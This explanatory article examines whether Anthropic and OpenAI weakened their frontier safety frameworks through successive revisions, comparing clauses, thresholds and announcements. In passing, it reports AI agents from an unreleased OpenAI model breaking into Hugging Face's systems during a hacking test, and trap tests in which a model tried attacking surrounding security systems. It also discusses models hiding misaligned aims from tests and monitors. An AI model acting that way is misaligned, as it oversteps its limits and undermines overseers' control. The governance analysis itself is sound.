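# The critique that AI labs weaken their safety commitments by revising their frontier safety frameworks

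## What the frameworks promise and what the critics claim

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and other companies followed. No law required these policies at the time. OpenAI issued a second version of its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026.

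Several critics argue that AI labs have weakened their safety policies by rewriting them. They include Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the watchdog site AI Lab Watch; Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research; the journalist Garrison Lovely; and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Their complaints vary, and Stein-Perlman thought one of the disputed rewrites was an improvement overall.

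### How a framework works

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model crosses the capability threshold for ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scores 50% on a set list of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

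The lab tests Heron every three months and each time its effective compute has grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning, leaving a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute before the real threshold. Suppose Heron shows nothing worrying at 10 units and is next tested at 40. In the worst case, the warning point was just above 10 and the real threshold is just above 60, so the lab still has time to stop at 40. If the buffer were smaller than the fourfold testing interval, Heron could pass the real threshold before the next test.

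Heron sets off the alarm at 40 units. Before training it any further, the lab must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that criminal hackers are unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. The lab also needs safeguards against misuse before it lets anyone use Heron. World-class experts must test these safeguards by spending dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously useful help from the model, and they must fail.

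If the security is ready, the lab switches it on and training continues. If it isn't, the lab pauses training and investigates. If the alarm was false, the lab writes better tests, updates the policy and resumes training. If it was real, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. If Heron has already passed the threshold, staff immediately lock down the weights, and the chief executive and head of security meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic backed this commitment to pause by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

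Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would suffice at Critical, so it promised to halt further development at that point until it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

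The pause is the part that would constrain companies most, and some left it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR had earlier advised Anthropic on the first RSP, under the name ARC Evals. Nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained a provision for updating the policy.

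### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the practice spread well beyond the companies that had started it. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish such frameworks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. The agreement, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than most voluntary pledges. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how it chose them, and to check how close its models were to reaching them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held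 in Paris in February 2025.

The signatories also allowed for changes. Because the science was still developing, they said their approaches to all the numbered commitments, including the promise not to deploy, "may evolve in the future", and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. Loosening a framework therefore does not by itself break the Seoul text, but failing to tell the public about the change or the reasons for it does. The text makes no exception, however, for a company whose rivals behave worse.

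Stein-Perlman was divided at the time, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. Part of him thought it was the best commitment available, short of everyone signing up to one specific RSP. But he also saw that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them, and he worried that a company could publish an essentially meaningless one without people noticing.

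The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen companies days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the top grade, a B-. Drawing on the same tracker, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, a United Nations agency, counted six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

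The letter grades are one group's opinion of how good the documents were. Whether a company published a framework at all is easier to verify, and the number that had done so did not grow much with time. METR's December 2025 list, compiled ten months after the deadline, still lacked six of the original sixteen companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. Those companies had no framework to weaken, but they are still relevant to the critics' conclusion about voluntary pledges because they show that a company can sign one and then miss the deadline.

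### What counts as a loosening

A revision loosens a framework if it permits something the earlier version forbade or removes a requirement. Labs commonly do this in six ways, each with real examples. Most of the examples below come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), and the two from OpenAI come from the April 2025 rewrite of its framework.

| Form of loosening | An example |
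|---|---|
| Dropping a risk category | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework |
| Raising a threshold | In July 2026 Anthropic ruled that AI-driven research does not cross its threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI is contributing |
| Lowering a safeguard | In May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security need not stop |
| Making a standard vaguer | In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to estimate future progress |
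| Testing less often | In the same revision it moved from testing every three months to every six |
| Adding a competitor clause | OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic presented the July 2026 change as settling how to interpret a threshold that had proved hard to define, and a reader could reasonably call it a clarification. Changes that make the wording vaguer are even harder to label, because whether a looser phrase permits something new depends on who interprets it, which is currently the company.

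Loosening a commitment is not always a mistake. Anthropic said it reduced how often it tests because the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to run frequent tests when they should have been improving the tests, which may well be true. The same revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, so judging whether a new version requires less overall means reading it clause by clause.

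### The argument, and its first premise

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. The labs offered their frameworks as commitments.
2. Later versions ask less of the labs than earlier ones did.
3. The labs announced the changes poorly, or made them just before the old rule would have applied.
4. So voluntary pledges do not reliably bind a lab.

Premise 3 matters more than it might seem to, because without it the critics would have evidence of change but little evidence of bad faith. A lab that relaxes a rule years before the rule has any effect may simply have learned something. If it relaxes the rule just before the rule would delay a product, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it would never have accepted the delay.

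The labs' own wording strongly supports premise 1. Anthropic introduced the first RSP as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and compared it to the safety testing that cars and aircraft go through before they reach the market. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was just as definite. OpenAI would release only models whose risk, after safeguards, it scored "medium" or below, and would continue to develop only those at "high" or below.

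Anthropic and OpenAI both said from the start that they would change their frameworks. Anthropic introduced its framework as a "public commitment" and warned in the same sentence that it "will evolve over time". OpenAI called its own a "living document" and set out a procedure for amending it: the team in charge writes up the proposed change with the evidence for and against, the Safety Advisory Group assesses it, and the leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The procedure is entirely internal and doesn't limit how far a revision can go.

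Anthropic gave readers stronger assurances. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company, and the company had to record the change in the document before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or an adjusted test. It foresaw a possible "substantial loosening" in response to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not relax its main rules in ordinary commercial conditions, although Anthropic had stated an expectation rather than made a promise.

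Other companies later hedged more openly. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta limited one of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable", which makes it hard to accuse the company of abandoning that commitment.

So premise 1 is true, but in too narrow a sense to show that the labs broke their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to follow the current version of their frameworks while it was in force and to change it only by a stated procedure. Neither promised that any particular rule would last, though Anthropic came close. A lab breaks its promise if it ignores a rule still in force or skips its own procedure, but not if it properly approves a revision. However, this defence supports the critics' conclusion in step 4 that the more freely a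 company can rewrite its pledge, the less the pledge binds it.

### Stein-Perlman's position

Stein-Perlman has followed these documents more closely than almost anyone outside the companies. In 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, which lists what AI companies should do for safety and scores them on their actions. He described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as an unfunded, unaffiliated, one-person project.

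He favours commitments. He argues that a lab that has settled on a good safety measure should announce it and show that it is carrying it out, partly because other labs may then follow. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is need not prevent this, since a lab can promise to take a given step if a given warning sign appears. For measures that are costly and do little good when only one company adopts them, he suggests that each lab promise to act once it has assurance that the others will too, and explain what assurance it would accept. He also wants labs to distinguish between describing a plan and binding themselves to it.

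Stein-Perlman objects mainly to vagueness. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his review of the April 2025 version, he found it better organised than the old one and more serious about the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. But the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that they do, or on what evidence. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He expects OpenAI to be able to declare the standard met whatever happens, and he points out that it can also change the framework again whenever it likes.

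Although he criticizes loosening, he therefore welcomed OpenAI's competitor clause. In 2025 he saw no chance that OpenAI would pause unilaterally, so he expected it either to admit that its safeguards were inadequate or to pretend they were fine. He preferred the admission, and thought the clause would make it easier because OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly any lowering of its safeguards. He did not trust the company to keep its further promise to stay more protective than the rival in question.

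Later events have made his point about the pause partly out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold. No rival had agreed to stop as well. The pause was only partial, whereas the 2025 framework prescribes a complete halt to a model's development once the model reaches Critical. OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the framework.

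## Whether later versions ask less: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework has had only two versions, so readers can check the critics' second premise, that later versions ask less, against the documents themselves.

| Clause | 2023 version | 2025 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Looser |
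| Risk levels | Four, scored with and without safeguards | Two, High and Critical, describing the model's abilities without safeguards | Unclear |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Release rule | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear |
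| Fine-tuned models | OpenAI tests them | Mentioned only for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Looser |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, at Critical only | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cyber | Stricter |
| Outside audits | Promised | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Looser |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions | Looser |

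On balance, the table supports the critics, and some large loosenings are easy to miss because they are in the threshold definitions. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction. In 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication to its Research Categories, which it studies but which don't trigger a halt. It also raised the threshold for automated AI research. In 2023 its example of a Critical ability was finding and confirming, unaided, a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold is a superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

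The cyberattack rule, by contrast, became stricter, because OpenAI lowered the threshold at which its duties start. The 2023 wording might never have applied, since perhaps no model will ever break "all software projects". The duties under the lower threshold started in 2026.

### Persuasion

Under the 2023 version, a model was rated High on persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying that such risks did not fit its criteria, which centre on thousands of deaths and grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Much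 of that happens after release, whereas the old category could have stopped a release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade of persuasion a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said persuasion might be existentially dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the removal, arguing persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

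Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but much less about models changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society should handle many of the milder problems, but did not think any society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with warning.

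Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing, at least for the top of the scale. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything would surely be capable of severe harm, even if today's chatbots are not. Persuasion is hard to test, but OpenAI had been testing for it and had rated its o1 model "medium", one level below the point at which the old rule would have required more safeguards. Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. Its category is narrower than OpenAI's old one and closer to what still worried Stein-Perlman, which suggests that OpenAI could have narrowed its category instead of deleting it.

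### The release rule

OpenAI's 2025 revision changed its release limit less than Goldman and Kahn's report suggests. They wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. But the 2023 limit applied to a model with its safeguards on, while "High" in the 2025 version describes what the model can do without them. OpenAI could release a model with High abilities under either version.

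Suppose Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI trains it to refuse and adds a monitor that checks for attempts to bypass the refusals. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI reruns its tests on the safeguarded model. If the testers only ask their questions directly, Heron refuses, gets a low score and goes on sale, even if a determined user could get around the safeguards within an afternoon. Stein-Perlman called the old approach "deeply confused" because safeguards that work against direct requests may fail against someone who tries harder.

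But OpenAI had also told its testers to look for the "worst known case". Testers who followed that instruction would use the trick themselves, find that Heron still had the dangerous ability, and block the release. Under the more flexible 2025 rule, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, can accept that the trick works and still recommend release if it expects the monitor to catch the user in time.

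So the new rule is stricter than the old one applied carelessly, but looser than the old one applied carefully. It is also more sensible, since it depends on whether harm would actually occur. But OpenAI gave up a score that it could fail, since "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached.

### The tests of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for the specific misuse it was worried about. In 2025 it promised to test versions that hardly ever refuse, and gave fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI does not mention this difference in any of the change log's twelve items. In the closest one, it promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities.

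Adler wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," in a post that Goldman and Kahn quoted. He was still "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and pointed out that OpenAI was not strictly required to do the work.

OpenAI's new wording suggests a defence. Under that wording, tests should reflect the access an attacker is expected to have. Outsiders can't fine-tune a model on OpenAI's servers unless OpenAI lets them, and if the company later enables fine-tuning for an existing model, that can bring the model back under the framework for a new assessment. The defence is weaker if someone steals the weights, because they could then fine-tune the model without OpenAI's permission, and the framework's security requirements exist partly because theft is possible.

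According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored both this promise and its promise of independent audits. He called the vaguer 2025 wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". If he is right, the revision ended few actual tests, but OpenAI would have broken a rule while it was in force, which is a more serious charge than revising one.

### The competitor clause

The 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities there and without comparable protections. OpenAI set four conditions. It must:

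- rigorously confirm that this has happened;
- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune in response to the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

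They have a point, because the conditions get easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If a competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguards are more protective, and the extra risk from a second unprotected model may look small. The public acknowledgement is the condition outsiders can check most easily. Stein-Perlman, who welcomed the clause, particularly praised the last condition, in which OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's.

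Rivals' behaviour can also affect decisions under the framework in a less noticeable way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk already created by other companies' models. None of the four conditions applies at that step, although OpenAI makes a general promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

### Better, but does it guarantee anything?

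Overall, Stein-Perlman considered the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The old framework had one sentence on misalignment. The new one lists several arguments OpenAI could make that a model is safe, such as that it follows instructions reliably or that monitors would catch it misbehaving. A subset of these arguments would be enough, but the framework does not specify which.

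He objected that much of the proposed evidence comes from watching how models behave in tests. A model hiding its aims could behave well in every test and cause a catastrophe later. He also noted that only the cyber category clearly triggered these protections, and that OpenAI set no safety buffer between its test results and its thresholds.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) gave a harsher assessment in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted the framework's clauses by how strongly they push OpenAI to act, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", and found none that demanded risk evaluation. The framework prioritised evaluating three of the 24 categories of AI risk in an MIT database. The chief executive could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and they classed the clause on the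 board's power to intervene as only a request.

The study by Coggins and colleagues is useful evidence of how little enforces the framework, but they did not analyse the 2023 version, so it does not show that the 2025 version is weaker. They denied that the framework demands anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which was equally true in 2023. Both versions contain the sentence that lets the leadership act without the advisory group, and both give the board the power to reverse decisions. Coggins and colleagues also criticised the framework for encouraging the release of models with "medium" abilities, which the 2023 version also permitted. Their findings support the critics' conclusion about voluntary pledges more than the premise that later versions require less.

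### The Critical level in practice

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so.

The trouble began in the summer of 2026, when agents running a different, unreleased OpenAI model on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

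On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. On 18 August, it announced that it would revise the framework. On 28 August, it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra Critical for cyberattacks and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

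The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In tests of its safeguards, where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack surrounding security systems when given a very hard hacking task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Further monitors would stop suspicious activity, even if this interrupted legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

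Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is disputable. It never completely halted development, since smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. A defender could argue that the duty to halt began only when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, and that by then it had worked out what safeguards were needed. The framework allows that reading, because it sets no deadline for the rating and does not require OpenAI to publish the standard. Still, OpenAI published only two broad aims and a list of measures, without stating what would count as meeting the standard. Stein-Perlman had predicted that OpenAI could always declare its safeguards sufficient. He had also warned against relying on evidence like Astra's clean record on the traps, though OpenAI did not rely on that alone.

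OpenAI reported, however, that the slowdown brought great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence that the framework's halt rule works.

Astra also allows a rough comparison of the two versions. Under the 2023 wording, attacks on one browser and one operating system would fall far short of "all software projects". Astra might still have counted as Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on its own, a criterion in both versions. Otherwise, OpenAI could have kept training it. Releasing it would probably have been harder, because OpenAI would have had to bring the risk down to "medium". Unless OpenAI's other protections caught the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, a careful tester might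 have found enough in them to score the risk higher. On this reading, the 2025 version required more of OpenAI during Astra's development and less at its release.

### The missing third version

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. In May it issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. That document said OpenAI would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

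OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported in November that the company had paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These practices are stricter than anything in the 2025 text, which is evidence against the claim that OpenAI has steadily weakened its commitments. But OpenAI set them out in blog posts rather than in the framework, so it could drop them without going through the framework's amendment procedure. The framework also offers little protection for OpenAI's preparedness team. The 2023 version required the team to report monthly to the leadership and the board, but the 2025 version specifies no duties for it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team*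 (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Whichever account is right, the current framework would have allowed OpenAI to disband it.

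## Whether the changes were quiet: Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

The critics' third premise combines two complaints, one about poor announcements and one about timing, and critics tend to use the word "quietly" for both. But a company can be open about a revision in one way and quiet in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

1. Did the company publish the new text?
2. Did it record the change in its change log?
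3. Did it point the change out in the announcement or summary that most people read?
4. Did outsiders have time to respond before the change mattered?

Anthropic's policy is a good test case because the company revised it three times between October 2024 and May 2025 and kept every version online. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to publish each new text before it took effect and to log "any differences from the prior draft". It did not promise to highlight the important differences or to give outsiders any notice of them.

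| Change | Published | Logged | Pointed out | Time before it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every six months (October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, since Anthropic had just missed the old deadline |
| Competitor clause (October 2024) | Yes | No | No | At least seven months |
| End of the promise to define ASL-4 (March 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Seven weeks |
| Exclusion of some insiders (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "minor" | Eight days |

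### The rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic was open about version 2.0 as a whole. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced it as a "significant update", and several of the eleven entries in the change log explicitly described a loosening.

One of those entries was the move from testing every three months to every six. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late under the old rule, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety buffer, a requirement that version 2.0 dropped. The company had relaxed two rules soon after falling short of them. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy had needed more flexibility.

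In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman noted that the new wording also allowed late testing. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full round of tests. If it checked after five and a half months and then again after seven and a half, it could start the full tests late without breaking any rule. He doubted Anthropic would do this, but the wording made it harder for him to say what the company had committed to.

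The threshold for autonomy changed more. A model used to reach ASL-3 if it scored 50% on self-copying tasks. Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint at a similar level of ability that only triggers further testing, and explained in the log that it no longer thought such a model would need ASL-3 protections. It added a threshold for AI research instead, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

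Anthropic defined a dramatic speed-up as two years of normal progress in one. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

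Stein-Perlman pointed out that this is harder to reach than "twice as fast" suggests. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors must together contribute a gain of about 290-fold in a year instead of the usual 8.4-fold. Because these gains compound, that equals about 2.7 years of ordinary progress, so AI would have to make that part of the work about 2.7 times as fast. He also warned that if a lab waits until it has measured a thousandfold gain over the past year, it will by then be progressing even faster.

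SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected that version 2.0 was both weaker and vaguer. It argued that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds and specific safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust its judgement. Stein-Perlman agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old one for autonomy, and that the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse were somewhat weaker. He did not think the threshold for weapons was really weaker, and he did not think the security standard was either, since both versions of it were vague. He accepted that the new text was vaguer overall, but thought SaferAI had exaggerated how precise the old one was.

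Stein-Perlman had made a similar mistake himself. He had accused Anthropic of treating a 50% score on five autonomy tasks as only a warning line when, on his reading, the 2023 policy made it the ASL-3 threshold. Another reader concluded from the wording that the threshold covered a class of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five were only examples. Stein-Perlman withdrew the criticism and corrected it wherever he had made it. If someone who studies these policies so closely could misread a central threshold, most people need more than the published text to understand what a lab has promised.

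He also changed his mind about security. At first he disliked that Anthropic had dropped many specific measures, but a commenter persuaded him that nobody can know in advance which measures will work best, and that committing to particular ones would waste effort. He still thought general commitments needed strong outside audits. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to ask outside experts for comments and to commission a yearly review of whether it had followed its procedures, but it left decisions on thresholds and safeguards to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy.

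### Anthropic's competitor clause

Anthropic left one of the most important changes in version 2.0 out of the log. It replaced the 2023 passage on extreme emergencies with a footnote about competitors. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

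Anthropic had rejected very similar reasoning in 2023. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that another company having a catastrophically risky model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

Anthropic also did not promise in the new clause to stay more protective than the rival, a limit that OpenAI accepted six months later.

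Anthropic introduced the log as a list of "the most notable changes", and this change seems to belong on it. The 2023 procedure required Anthropic to note any update in the document. The footnote was in the document, but readers could not tell from the log that it was new. Anthropic came closer to breaching its own procedure by leaving this change out of the log than it did with any other change in this period.

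Outsiders could still find the clause by comparing the two versions, and Stein-Perlman printed the old and new passages together. He thought the idea was fine but wanted Anthropic to plan to raise a much louder alarm. For example, he suggested that it state how many casualties a year it expected to cause and explain that it was taking such a risk only because holding back would be even more dangerous.

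### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic described only the first few safety levels in detail. To make up for this, it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before further training any model that had set off the ASL-3 alarm. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, set off that alarm, the lab could not train Heron further until it had decided which abilities would call for ASL-4 and how to test for them. Without the promise, Heron could acquire those abilities before anyone had written a test to detect them.

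On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The same day, Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4 and might have abandoned its promise to do so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee called Lovely's claim false and said the company had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds before releasing it.

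Anthropic withdrew the promise in two steps. First, version 2.0 moved the deadline. The 2023 text had required tests for the ASL-4 thresholds to exist before training continued, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to test a model against those thresholds before deploying it under ASL-3. Anthropic did not log this change, although a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suspected at the time that the old requirement was gone.

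Anthropic took the second step in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and stated it explicitly in the log. It had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But on its web page summarising each version, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment without explaining that it replaced an old one. The spokesperson had therefore sent Lovely to the version that weakened the promise without a log entry, rather than to version 2.1, in which Anthropic openly ended it.

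Anthropic has a fair defence on the separate question of whether it kept the promise in substance. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 protections. It also set a separate threshold for the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which requires at least ASL-4 security. The employee who answered Lovely cited a different research threshold, AI R&D-4, which despite its number requires only ASL-3 security and a written case that the model's possible misalignment is under control.

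Lovely responded that the 2023 promise covered detailed "warning sign" tests as well as thresholds, and that the policy did not contain the tests. Anthropic had run tests, but it had not committed to them in the policy beforehand. It also had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards, though the 2023 text is ambiguous about whether it had promised to do so by then.

Lovely accepted that companies should update their policies as they learn, but wanted them to distinguish between clarifying a detail and going back on a commitment. The article proposed that Anthropic clearly flag any change significant enough to need the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since Anthropic has to consult the trust on every change, in practice it would have to flag them all.

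### The insider footnote

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which changed a single footnote about ASL-3 security against theft of the weights. Anthropic had previously promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign government. It now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

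Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights.

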